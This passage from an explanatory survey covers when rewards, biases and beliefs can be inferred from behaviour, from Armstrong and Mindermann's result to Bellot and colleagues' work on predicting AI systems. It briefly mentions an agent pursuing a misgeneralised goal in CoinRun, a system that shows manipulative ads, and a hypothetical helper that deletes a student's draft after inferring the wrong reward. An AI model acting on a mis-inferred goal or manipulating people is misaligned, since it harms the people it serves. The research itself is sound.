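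The guarantee fails if the learner gains control over something the teacher could not influence. Suppose the landlord sets the heating for the whole office building. Watching the woman may show that she opens the window more often on warm days, but not whether she is happier on those days. A helper that controls the thermostat would have to find that out another way.

### Assuming that the reward is simple

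Assumptions about the form of the reward can make up for missing variation. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues next assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. The same two environments then determined the reward exactly, leaving no unknown constant. The ambiguity had come from rewards that depend on productivity in arbitrary ways, which the assumption rules out.

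*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about a teacher whose reward may change over time. The first is that the reward changes rarely. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and extends each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. This always finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes. In a 5-by-5 grid where the true reward changed five times in 50 steps, the algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million recorded paths. With 200,000 paths it found only about one, because a history with fewer changes still fit the noisier data.

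They also assume that the reward is always a weighted sum of the same few features, which the learner does not know in advance. They tested their method on an agent attracted to its home and to water, with weights that drifted over time. After learning the reward in an open grid, they used it to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers and in one with sticky squares that often hold the agent in place. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the agent's behaviour under each prediction, where higher is better.

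| Prediction based on | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| A reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| The agent's old policy, copied | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| An older method with drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| An older method with an unchanging reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The reward with few features did almost as well as the true one. In the grid with barriers, both older methods did worse than copying the old policy, so inferring a reward is no improvement on imitation if the learner picks the wrong reward. Shehab and colleagues do not prove that their assumptions identify a single reward, and the agent's true reward in this test did have only two features. If a teacher's goals were more complicated, the method would still return a simple reward that fits the observed behaviour.

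### A teacher that responds to other players

When the teacher plays against someone else, the opponent's strategy is part of its environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses the example of rangers and poachers. The rangers commit to a patrol schedule and the poacher responds to it softmax-rationally, so the poacher's choices depend only on the average reward of each site under that schedule. Suppose the rangers guard a waterhole half the time, and two poachers differ only in their rewards there. The first gains 10 when it is unguarded and loses 10 when it is guarded, while the second gains or loses 1. Both get 0 on average, so they behave identically under this schedule. If the rangers stop guarding the waterhole, the first poacher has ten times as much to gain there and will choose it more often than the second.

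Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, because of this ambiguity, whichever fixed strategy the leader (here the rangers) plays while the learner watches, no method can guarantee more than a 50% chance that the leader's next strategy will be close to the best one, even with unlimited data. If the leader instead varies its strategy to learn as much as possible, its expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, and no method can improve on that rate in general. In simulated anti-poaching games, the method that varied the patrols did about as well as or better than every alternative. These results hold for games in which no state carries over from one round to the next.

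An outsider who only watches the rangers and the poacher learns more if the rangers happen to change their schedule. But rangers have little reason to change a schedule that works.

### The variation that a passive learner gets

In all these results, the teacher's reward stays the same while its environment changes, and the learner knows what has changed. Rolland and colleagues point out that a single teacher can take the place of several if its environment changes over time, as economies constantly do. But the environment has to change in ways that help the learner tell possible rewards apart. The Danish car tax, for example, hardly changed. And if every warm room the woman has ever used was also quiet, then however often she moves office, her choices won't show whether she wants warmth or quiet.

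Researchers can deliberately produce the same thing in artificial agents. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" predicted the same behaviour, and more levels of this kind could not have distinguished them. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still skilfully avoiding obstacles.

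*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such coincidences systematically. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. An agent whose target is a red cross may be looking for red things, crosses or both, and the training mazes do not show which. There were 12 possible targets. Twelve agents learned to find one target each, and 96 more learned a first target and then a second. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that could contain a second, worthless object, for a total of 298 agents.

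They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to find. Each agent faced all 276 pairs of objects 100 times. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, as in a softmax-rational model, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, and an observer could learn them quickly once the mazes separated colour from shape.

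An observer could not have inferred these preferences from the training target alone. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. An agent trained to find red crosses mainly went for crosses, while one trained to find red diamonds mainly went for red objects. Earlier training also affected preferences. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Someone who watched it only in its final training mazes would have had no reason to suspect this.

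Knowing how an agent was trained can partly make up for not watching it in different environments. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training targets, using 57 parameters shared by all the agents. The model identified the preferred object in 79% of clear cases, counting only the runs in which an agent reached one of the two objects. A version given only the last stage of training identified it in 72%. All the agents had the same network design and training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. Image-processing networks of this type are known to favour shape over colour, so agents with a different design might learn other goals from the same mazes.

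## When the teacher's rationality is unknown

So far the learner has known how the teacher turns its wants into actions, either without mistakes or with softmax errors. Nobody knows this about a real person. The woman in the office may go next door every day because she likes it there or out of a habit she would gladly drop, and the record of her movements fits both explanations. The learner now has to use that record to infer both what she wants and how her behaviour depends on it.

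### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of this task with no practical obstacles. The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable representation of roughly what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* and considered it wide open, even for a toy world.

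The table makes prediction trivial, but to do better than the person, a machine has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair". Machine learning usually judges a model by how well it predicts, but that standard doesn't help in finding the right error model. A simple error model works well enough for driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally, but Christiano doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

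There may be no correct reward function to infer. Evolution shaped the human brain, so the most principled answer to what it optimises may be reproductive success, which no one wants a machine to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes even the assumptions that human behaviour approximately maximises expected utility and that a reward function can represent human preferences. Even if a person does have a reward function, a learner can't find it from behaviour alone.

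### A teacher as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a teacher by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the teacher's skill, biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner knows π and the environment exactly, so further observation would add no information.

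Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Potential shaping left the learner with a class of related rewards, but here the class contains every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

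Three pairs fit any policy and are very easy to construct. In the office, where the woman goes whenever she is in A and stays whenever she is in B, they look like this:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What the woman wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Go in A and stay in B, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Greedy | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going in A and for staying in B, otherwise 0 | To do exactly what she does |
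| Anti-greedy | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going in A and for staying in B, otherwise 0 | To do anything else |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*. All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but they have incompatible implications for a helper. If the indifferent pair is right, the helper may do anything. If the greedy pair is right, the helper should leave her routine alone, and if the anti-greedy pair is right, the helper should stop her at every step.

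### How much a helper can lose

The *regret* of a policy is how much less value it achieves than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. It implies that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is a reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

To see why, let R be the reward with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and let M be that gap. If the true reward is R, the helper's policy falls short of the best one by some amount x, which is its regret. If the true reward is −R, the policy that was worst under R is now the best, so the helper's regret is M − x. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

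In the office, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, values lie between −10 and 10. The largest possible regret is 20, so no helper can guarantee a regret below 10. Watching the woman does not improve the guarantee, because both R and −R fit whatever she does.

The bound applies to the worst case. A learner with good reason to think some pairs more probable than others could expect to do much better, and simplicity is the obvious candidate for such a reason.

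### Why simplicity does not single out the truth

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A learner that follows this rule halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit in the pair's shortest program.

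If a program describes a planner and a reward that together produce the policy, we can turn it into a program for the policy by adding one instruction that runs the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.

Adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a program for a degenerate pair. The indifferent pair needs a planner that ignores its input and returns the policy, plus a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs a reward that checks whether an action is the one the policy takes, plus a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs the same code as the greedy pair, with two minus signs added. All three programs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible description.

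The true pair is probably longer, because it contains everything in the policy plus a judgement about which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the price someone pays, but a planner must also specify how much of that price comes from the irrelevant number, which varies by person and product.

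People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, opinions differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone who divides behaviour into wants and mistakes is therefore adding information that the behaviour does not contain. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples.

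Preferring simple explanations would fail even if the conjecture were false. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so whenever (p, R) fits, (−p, −R) fits too. The reversal adds almost nothing to the program's length, since a program that finds the smallest number is about as long as one that finds the largest. A preference for short programs therefore gives the learner no good reason to think that the woman is pursuing what she likes with a few mistakes rather than pursuing what she hates with the same mistakes.

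All this depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the operations above add at most c bits for some small c. They don't specify how small c must be, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Still, choosing a different language is unlikely to solve the problem, because finding a maximum takes a few lines in any common language, and a designer who gives the true pair a short name must already know which pair it is.

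Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help either. If only the reward has to be simple, the learner selects the indifferent pair, because its reward is zero. If only the planner has to be simple, the learner selects the greedy or anti-greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but the learner can then combine the indifferent pair in some states with the greedy pair in the rest. A penalty on running time still allows the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself.

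### Why more environments do not help

In the earlier examples, a locked door or a new maze could distinguish between rewards because the learner knew how the teacher would act under each one. Without that knowledge, behaviour in a new environment may reflect either the reward or the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count this as a third kind of ambiguity, after Amin and Singh's representational and experimental kinds.

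Suppose the woman stops trying the door once someone has locked it. If the learner assumes that her reward hasn't changed, this rules out the greedy pair, which predicts that she would keep trying. The indifferent pair is still possible because its planner can return one policy for the open door and another for the locked one. The reversal of the true pair is also still possible, because its two minus signs cancel and it predicts the same behaviour as the true pair in every environment. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that a teacher that maximises a reward behaves just like one that minimises its negative.

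The post *humans have no values* gives an example without any reversal. An agent keeps pressing one of two buttons, but switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. Pressing X may change what the agent wants, or it may stop the agent from doing what it still wants to do. A learner that watches a thousand presses of X can predict the agent perfectly and still be unable to tell which explanation is correct.

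### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. The post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that can distinguish planner-reward pairs even when the pairs produce the same policy.

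One such assumption is that people are right when they say they regret something. If the woman comes back from next door and says she wishes she had stayed at her desk, this assumption rules out the greedy pair, under which she always does what she wants. Without the assumption, her remark is just more behaviour for a planner to reproduce. The assumption can be false, because people sometimes lie. But it is short, and the post *Normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that a simple assumption may be enough to single out a very complex reward.

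A learner can also reasonably assume that teachers are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-greedy pair, under which the woman fails at every step, and the reversal of any competent teacher. However, it favours the other two degenerate pairs over the truth. Whatever she does is optimal under the greedy pair's reward or a reward of zero, so both pairs give her a regret of exactly zero, while a real person with biases has some regret. A learner that favours competence therefore needs another assumption, such as a limit on which rewards are plausible.

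Armstrong and Mindermann also consider examining the teacher's internal decision process. Alice, who holds a full house at poker, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both rewards, even though one is the exact negative of the other. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and we have no such labels for the variables in a human brain.

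The choice of assumption matters in practice when a machine can influence its teacher. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements. If the system assumes that people always act rationally, it will conclude that those who buy the products really like them. If it assumes that advertisements can override people's judgement, it may count the same purchases as harm.

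### Choosing from a list of known biases

A more modest approach is to list a few ways people err and infer the reward and the error together. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2016 with Bayesian inference over preferences and biases. The theorem doesn't apply to such a learner because its list contains no planners that ignore the reward or act against it.

One of their biases was *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly at first as it is delayed, then more slowly. People often prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days some of them take the $100 rather than wait another day. A *naive* discounter does not foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* one plans around it. Shah and colleagues simulated both in a grid where the shorter route to a large reward passes a small one. The naive agent stops at the small reward,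 and the sophisticated agent takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. A learner that assumes the agent is rational might conclude that the naive agent likes the small reward best.

In a 2017 warning about wrong models of the teacher, cited by Shah and colleagues, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of a woman with nine days to finish a tedious paper. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. In their simulation she waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that allows only for softmax errors is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes it after all, the learner attributes all her behaviour to noise and is almost as uncertain as it was at the start. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't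 care.

The approach fails if the true bias is missing from the list. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

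Checking a learner's predictions may not reveal such an error. Steinhardt and Evans consider someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts their behavior on 99% of the days. A theory with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the person plans may do worse, and a learner that selects for accuracy will then discard it.

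A known bias can make the learner's task easier. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one is. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. Chan and colleagues also found that a wrong model of the bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves.

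### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could learn the planner itself, without the list. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy, and they assumed that the teacher plans the same way in all similar environments. That assumption does not exclude reversed planners, so they tried two additions. In the first, the learner is given the teacher's rewards in some tasks, learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others. In the second, they assumed that the teacher is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the teacher's behaviour.

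The teachers were 12 simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The agents were of six types, each with and without softmax noise: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, and overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the version with known rewards, 7,000 of them came with the reward. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

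| What the learner assumes | Share of the maximum reward, average over all teachers |
|---|---|
| The teacher is optimal | 67% |
| The teacher is softmax-rational | 80% |
| The rewards in some tasks are known | 90% |
| The teacher is close to optimal | 86% |
| Only that the planner stays the same | 3% |

Learning the planner thus beat both standard assumptions on average. The learner in the last row, whose network did not start from an optimal planner, recovered almost none of the reward but was better at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal teacher's actions, against 64% for the learner that had started from an optimal planner. Christiano's warning about accuracy holds in this experiment, because a test of predictions in new environments would have favoured the learner whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

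The networks also had a drawback, since they plan only approximately. A learner that assumed the teacher was optimal and used an exact planner instead of a network earned 98% of the maximum from an optimal teacher, while the learned planners earned about 87%. It also did better than the learned planners with the five biased teachers that had no noise, earning between 88% and 99%. Shah and colleagues suggest that in these grids a learner mainly has to find the best square, and most biased teachers eventually go there. But with a noisy teacher that was otherwise unbiased, the learner with the exact planner earned only 9%, because it treated every random mistake as a preference.

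Better networks could remove the loss from approximate planning, but the method would still need one of the two additions, and a passive observer has no tasks for which someone has told it the true reward. The method also assumes that people plan in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, since a person may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem.

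### Which errors an inference survives

Every model of human planning will be wrong in some respect. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the standard models can be before the inferred reward is misleading. In their setup, the learner assumes one planner while the teacher uses another, and the learner picks a reward that would produce the observed policy if its assumption were true. The inference is robust to the error if this reward always has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, always ranks all policies in the same order.

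A learner that assumes the teacher is optimal cannot tolerate any error in that assumption. A learner that assumes the teacher is softmax-rational, in the sense that the teacher values actions as if it would act perfectly afterwards, can tolerate a wrong value of λ, which controls how random the teacher's choices are. If only λ is wrong, all inferred rewards are scaled by the same factor and their ranking stays correct. No other error preserves the whole ranking.

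The learner can still find the best policies under many more kinds of error. The learner succeeds as long as the teacher takes every action with some probability and its best actions most often, however the teacher distributes its mistakes among the other actions. This condition covers lapses of attention but not the biases that made the problem hard. A procrastinator waits on most days even though working would be better, and someone with a bad habit usually follows it.

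The condition can fail even for a teacher with no bias in the ordinary sense. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single comfortable chair, worth 0.1 per step, and another leads to a room with ten plain chairs, worth 0. Cao and colleagues' teacher, which values randomness in its own choices, prefers the plain chairs because choosing among ten at random earns a bonus of log 10 ≈ 2.3 per step when λ = 1. A learner that assumes the other kind of softmax-rational teacher concludes that the plain chairs are better.

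Errors in the discount factor or the environment are more dangerous. If the learner has either even slightly wrong, none of the standard models is guaranteed to find the best policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that a discount factor with even a tiny error does not guarantee nearly correct results, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that no bound below 0.5 holds. Two rewards at that distance are almost unrelated.

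Adding a deposit to the sitting reward, as in the earlier example, shows how this happens. Suppose the woman has the sitting reward and a discount factor of 0.89, but the learner believes the discount factor is 0.9. Her behaviour then also fits a reward with a much larger deposit, which gives −900 for entering B, 101 for each step there, and 1,000 for leaving. If a helper plans with this reward and the correct discount factor of 0.89, staying in B is worth 918, less than the 1,000 for leaving, and entering loses at least 10. The helper will therefore take her out of B and keep her in A.

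Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the learner knows enough about the form of the reward. For instance, if only a single transition earns any reward, assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm, because the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. A woman who goes next door 50.1% of the time and one who goes 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but may have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. Their proof uses only rewards close to zero, which describe teachers who are nearly indifferent to what happens. They suggest excluding such rewards from the start.

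There is no similar way to set aside errors in the discount factor. Researchers usually choose its value somewhat arbitrarily, and the teacher's behaviour often reveals little about which value she used. Many studies also suggest that people discount hyperbolically, in which case no single discount factor describes them. Even a learner that knows exactly where every action leads can infer the wrong goal if the teacher is mistaken about the environment, for example because she believes that a locked door is open.

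## When the teacher's beliefs and actions are unknown

So far the learner has mostly assumed that the teacher knows how the environment works, and has explained her actions by what she wants and how well she plans. If her beliefs are also unknown, different goals combined with different beliefs can lead to the same action, even if the learner knows exactly how she plans.

### One act, two explanations

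Suppose someone locks the door and the woman still tries it from room A 80% of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, at least two explanations fit. She may believe that the door is open and value being in B at 1.54 per step. Or she may know that it is locked and value trying it at 1.39 more than sitting still. A helper should unlock the door if she wants to be in B, but unlocking it does nothing for her if she just enjoys trying it. A colleague could distinguish the two explanations by telling her about the lock, because she would then carry on as before only if she enjoys trying the door.

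A false belief about a lock does not last, because the first failed attempt corrects it. Other beliefs may go unchecked for much longer. Suppose she goes next door to wait for a phone call that can come only once, such as a job offer. Waiting there reduces her comfort by 0.5, the call is worth u to her, and she believes that it will come today with probability p. Ignoring later days, her log-odds of going are p × u − 0.5. If she goes 80% of the time, p × u must be 1.89. She may want the job mildly (u = 2.1) and be 90% sure of the call, or want it badly (u = 18.9) and be only 10% sure. Her behaviour depends only on the product, so neither factor can be inferred from it. If she now hears that the call is certain to come today, she will go 83% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second.

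Decision theorists separate the two factors with bets. If the woman prefers a bet that pays $10 when the phone rings to one that pays $10 when a coin lands heads, she thinks the call is more likely than not, however much she values the job. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that a theorem by Leonard Savage can be used to fit a single utility function and a single set of beliefs to an agent's behaviour. But Savage's approach requires choices between a vast range of bets, which a passive learner cannot offer, and it assumes that $10 is worth the same to the woman whether or not she gets the job. A successful fit also doesn't prove that the agent has such beliefs, since it may be possible to fit a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts at random.

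### What it takes to recover both

Rawat and Rust ask whether a policy determines the rewards, the discount factor and the teacher's beliefs together. It does not without further restrictions. In the earlier example with 100 states and four actions, it takes about 40,000 numbers to describe the teacher's beliefs about where each action leads, but the policy supplies only 300. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) studies teachers that act optimally according to their own, possibly wrong, model of the task. It likewise calls inferring both the model and the reward ill-posed in general.

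Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the teacher's beliefs match the real probabilities. The learner can estimate those probabilities from the data, so only the reward and the discount factor remain unknown. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord that certain restrictions on the reward then make the discount factor identifiable as well.

Some IRL methods implicitly assume rational expectations. *Model-free* methods use the recorded transitions directly instead of estimating transition probabilities. Lee and colleagues (2026) used one to study readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to read on. That decision depends on what a reader expects of the next episode, but the method uses the episode that actually followed. If readers kept hoping for better episodes than they got, the method could overestimate how much they enjoyed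 what they read.

If the learner knows the reward, it can instead infer the teacher's beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the study inferred how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances, and argued that distorted beliefs explain their suboptimal play. This conclusion depends on the assumed reward, since a server who was saving energy for the next game would look misinformed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, also infer people's beliefs about the effects of actions from their behaviour.

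A learner can recover a whole model of the world if it knows the teacher's utility and sees the teacher act under enough different conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt well to every local change in their environment. Under some regularity assumptions, a learner can recover the causal relations that matter for such an agent's utility exactly if the agent always adapts optimally, and approximately if it falls slightly short. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments, and one of them gradually becomes less effective. The point at which the doctor switches shows how well the doctor thinks the other one works. Amin and Singh measured rewards in much the same way, using gambles with known probabilities. But a passive learner will not see its teacher respond to every local change.

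Other researchers model the beliefs directly. In Baker and colleagues' *Bayesian theory of mind*, an observer treats people as planners who may be wrong about the world, and infers both what they believe and what they want. Hoiles and colleagues assume that gathering information has a cost, and use YouTube comments to infer both that cost and the reward. Both approaches restrict how beliefs can arise, and their results depend on those restrictions.

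Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model with strong assumptions, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave in a field experiment. They also find relatively little work on whether people make suboptimal choices because they are unable to optimise or because they hold irrational beliefs.

### When the learner knows the utility but not the world model

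In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what a learner can predict about the decisions of its teacher, an AI system, in a new environment. The learner sees the system's decisions, their results and the utility that the system maximises, which is far more than it can see of a person. Only the system's model of how the world works is hidden.

Bellot and colleagues represent the hidden model as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each variable from other variables and hidden factors. To work out the effect of an intervention, in which someone fixes a variable from outside, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value and leave the other equations alone. The equations only have to track the system's behaviour, and the system doesn't need to contain anything like them.

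A system is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for all the variables there after every possible decision. Assuming that a system is grounded is similar to assuming rational expectations, but only for the environment where the learner has watched it. The assumption might be reasonable for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment.

After a change in the environment, the system is *weakly predictable* if the learner can rule out at least one decision as suboptimal under every model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the learner can rule out all decisions but one. Even weak predictability is a useful safety guarantee if the learner can rule out the dangerous decision.

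### Two models that fit the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for patients with low or high blood pressure. Hidden factors divide the patients into five equally common types. The learner cannot observe the types, but it is given the frequency of each combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment. Then the patients start taking a second drug, which keeps everyone's blood pressure high. In the table, 1 is a good outcome and 0 a bad one.

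| Patient type | Blood pressure before the drug | Before: treatment 0 | Before: treatment 1 | Model M, fixed high: treatment 0 | Model M, fixed high: treatment 1 | Model N, fixed high: treatment 0 | Model N, fixed high: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | low | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
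| 5 | low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good outcomes | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Models M and N are the same for everything that happened before the second drug. They are also the same for types 1 and 4, who had high blood pressure anyway, so the drug changes nothing for them. They differ for the other three types, whom nobody has seen with high blood pressure. The system will now choose treatment 1 if its model is M and treatment 0 if its model is N.

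M and N are only two of the models that fit. Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* as the difference in expected utility between two decisions according to the system's own model, and ask how low it can be. Among the 40% of patients with naturally high blood pressure, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Counting only successes in this group, treatment 1 works for 40% of all patients and treatment 0 for 20%. A model can predict anything about the remaining 60%.

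In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of the remaining patients and treatment 0 works for all of them. The gap is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, as in model N. In the worst case for treatment 0, it fails for all of the remaining patients and treatment 1 works for all of them, so the gap is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Either treatment could be the worse one, so the learner cannot rule out either. Without any data the gap could be as low as −1, so the data narrow the range only a little.

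### Why common situations are easier to predict

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. The learner can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision's worst case, among the models that fit the data, is better than the first decision's best case. When this condition fails, two models fit all the data but make opposite decisions optimal, so better analysis of the same data would not help.

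The models can disagree only about patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, and there are few of them if high blood pressure is common in the data. Suppose that 90% of patients have high blood pressure instead of 40%, and that treatment 1 still works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Treatment 1 then works for at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 55% (half of the 90%, plus the other 10%), so the learner can rule out treatment 0. With these success rates, the learner can rule it out whenever more than two thirds of patients have naturally high blood pressure. Because there are only two treatments, the system is then also strongly predictable.

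Grounding the system in several environments also helps, because the learner can use whichever one gives the tightest limit on how well each decision could do.

The theorem applies when the learner knows exactly what the intervention does. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the learner can't rule out any decision, whatever it has seen, and the gap can again be as low as −1. Partial information about the new environment can improve this bound. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure for unknown reasons. For patients with high blood pressure, the gap is then at least −0.55 for treatment 1, but the lower bound for treatment 0 is still −1. These bounds are not tight, so the system may be more predictable than they suggest.

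### Looser assumptions about the system

Real systems will not be perfectly grounded and may not pursue exactly the utility that the learner measures. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under weaker assumptions, with blood pressure fixed at high.

| Assumption | Lower bound on the gap, treatment 1 | Lower bound on the gap, treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded and pursues the measured utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
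| Its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of cases with a good outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a proxy with no known link to the outcome | −1 | −1 |

They estimated the second row by random sampling, so it is slightly optimistic. Moving a probability of 0.1 in the least favourable way gives −0.6 and −0.9. The third row shows that a learner that does not see the system's true utility can still infer something if it knows how that utility relates to something it does see. The last row is closest to the case of a learner watching a person, whose utility appears nowhere in the record. Such a learner can predict nothing about the new environment until it assumes something about what the person wants.

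A system may also fail to notice small differences in utility. The learner can then rule out a decision only if another is better by more than the smallest difference the system reliably notices.

Knowing about causes makes prediction easier. Models M and N can disagree because patients with low blood pressure may differ from the others in hidden ways. If blood pressure varied purely by chance, patients with naturally high blood pressure would have the same results as patients whose blood pressure is fixed at high, and treatment 1 would be better, by 100% to 50%. Bellot and colleagues derive tighter bounds from a weaker assumption, that an observed variable accounts for the hidden differences. This assumption helps to predict the system only if the system's own model includes it.

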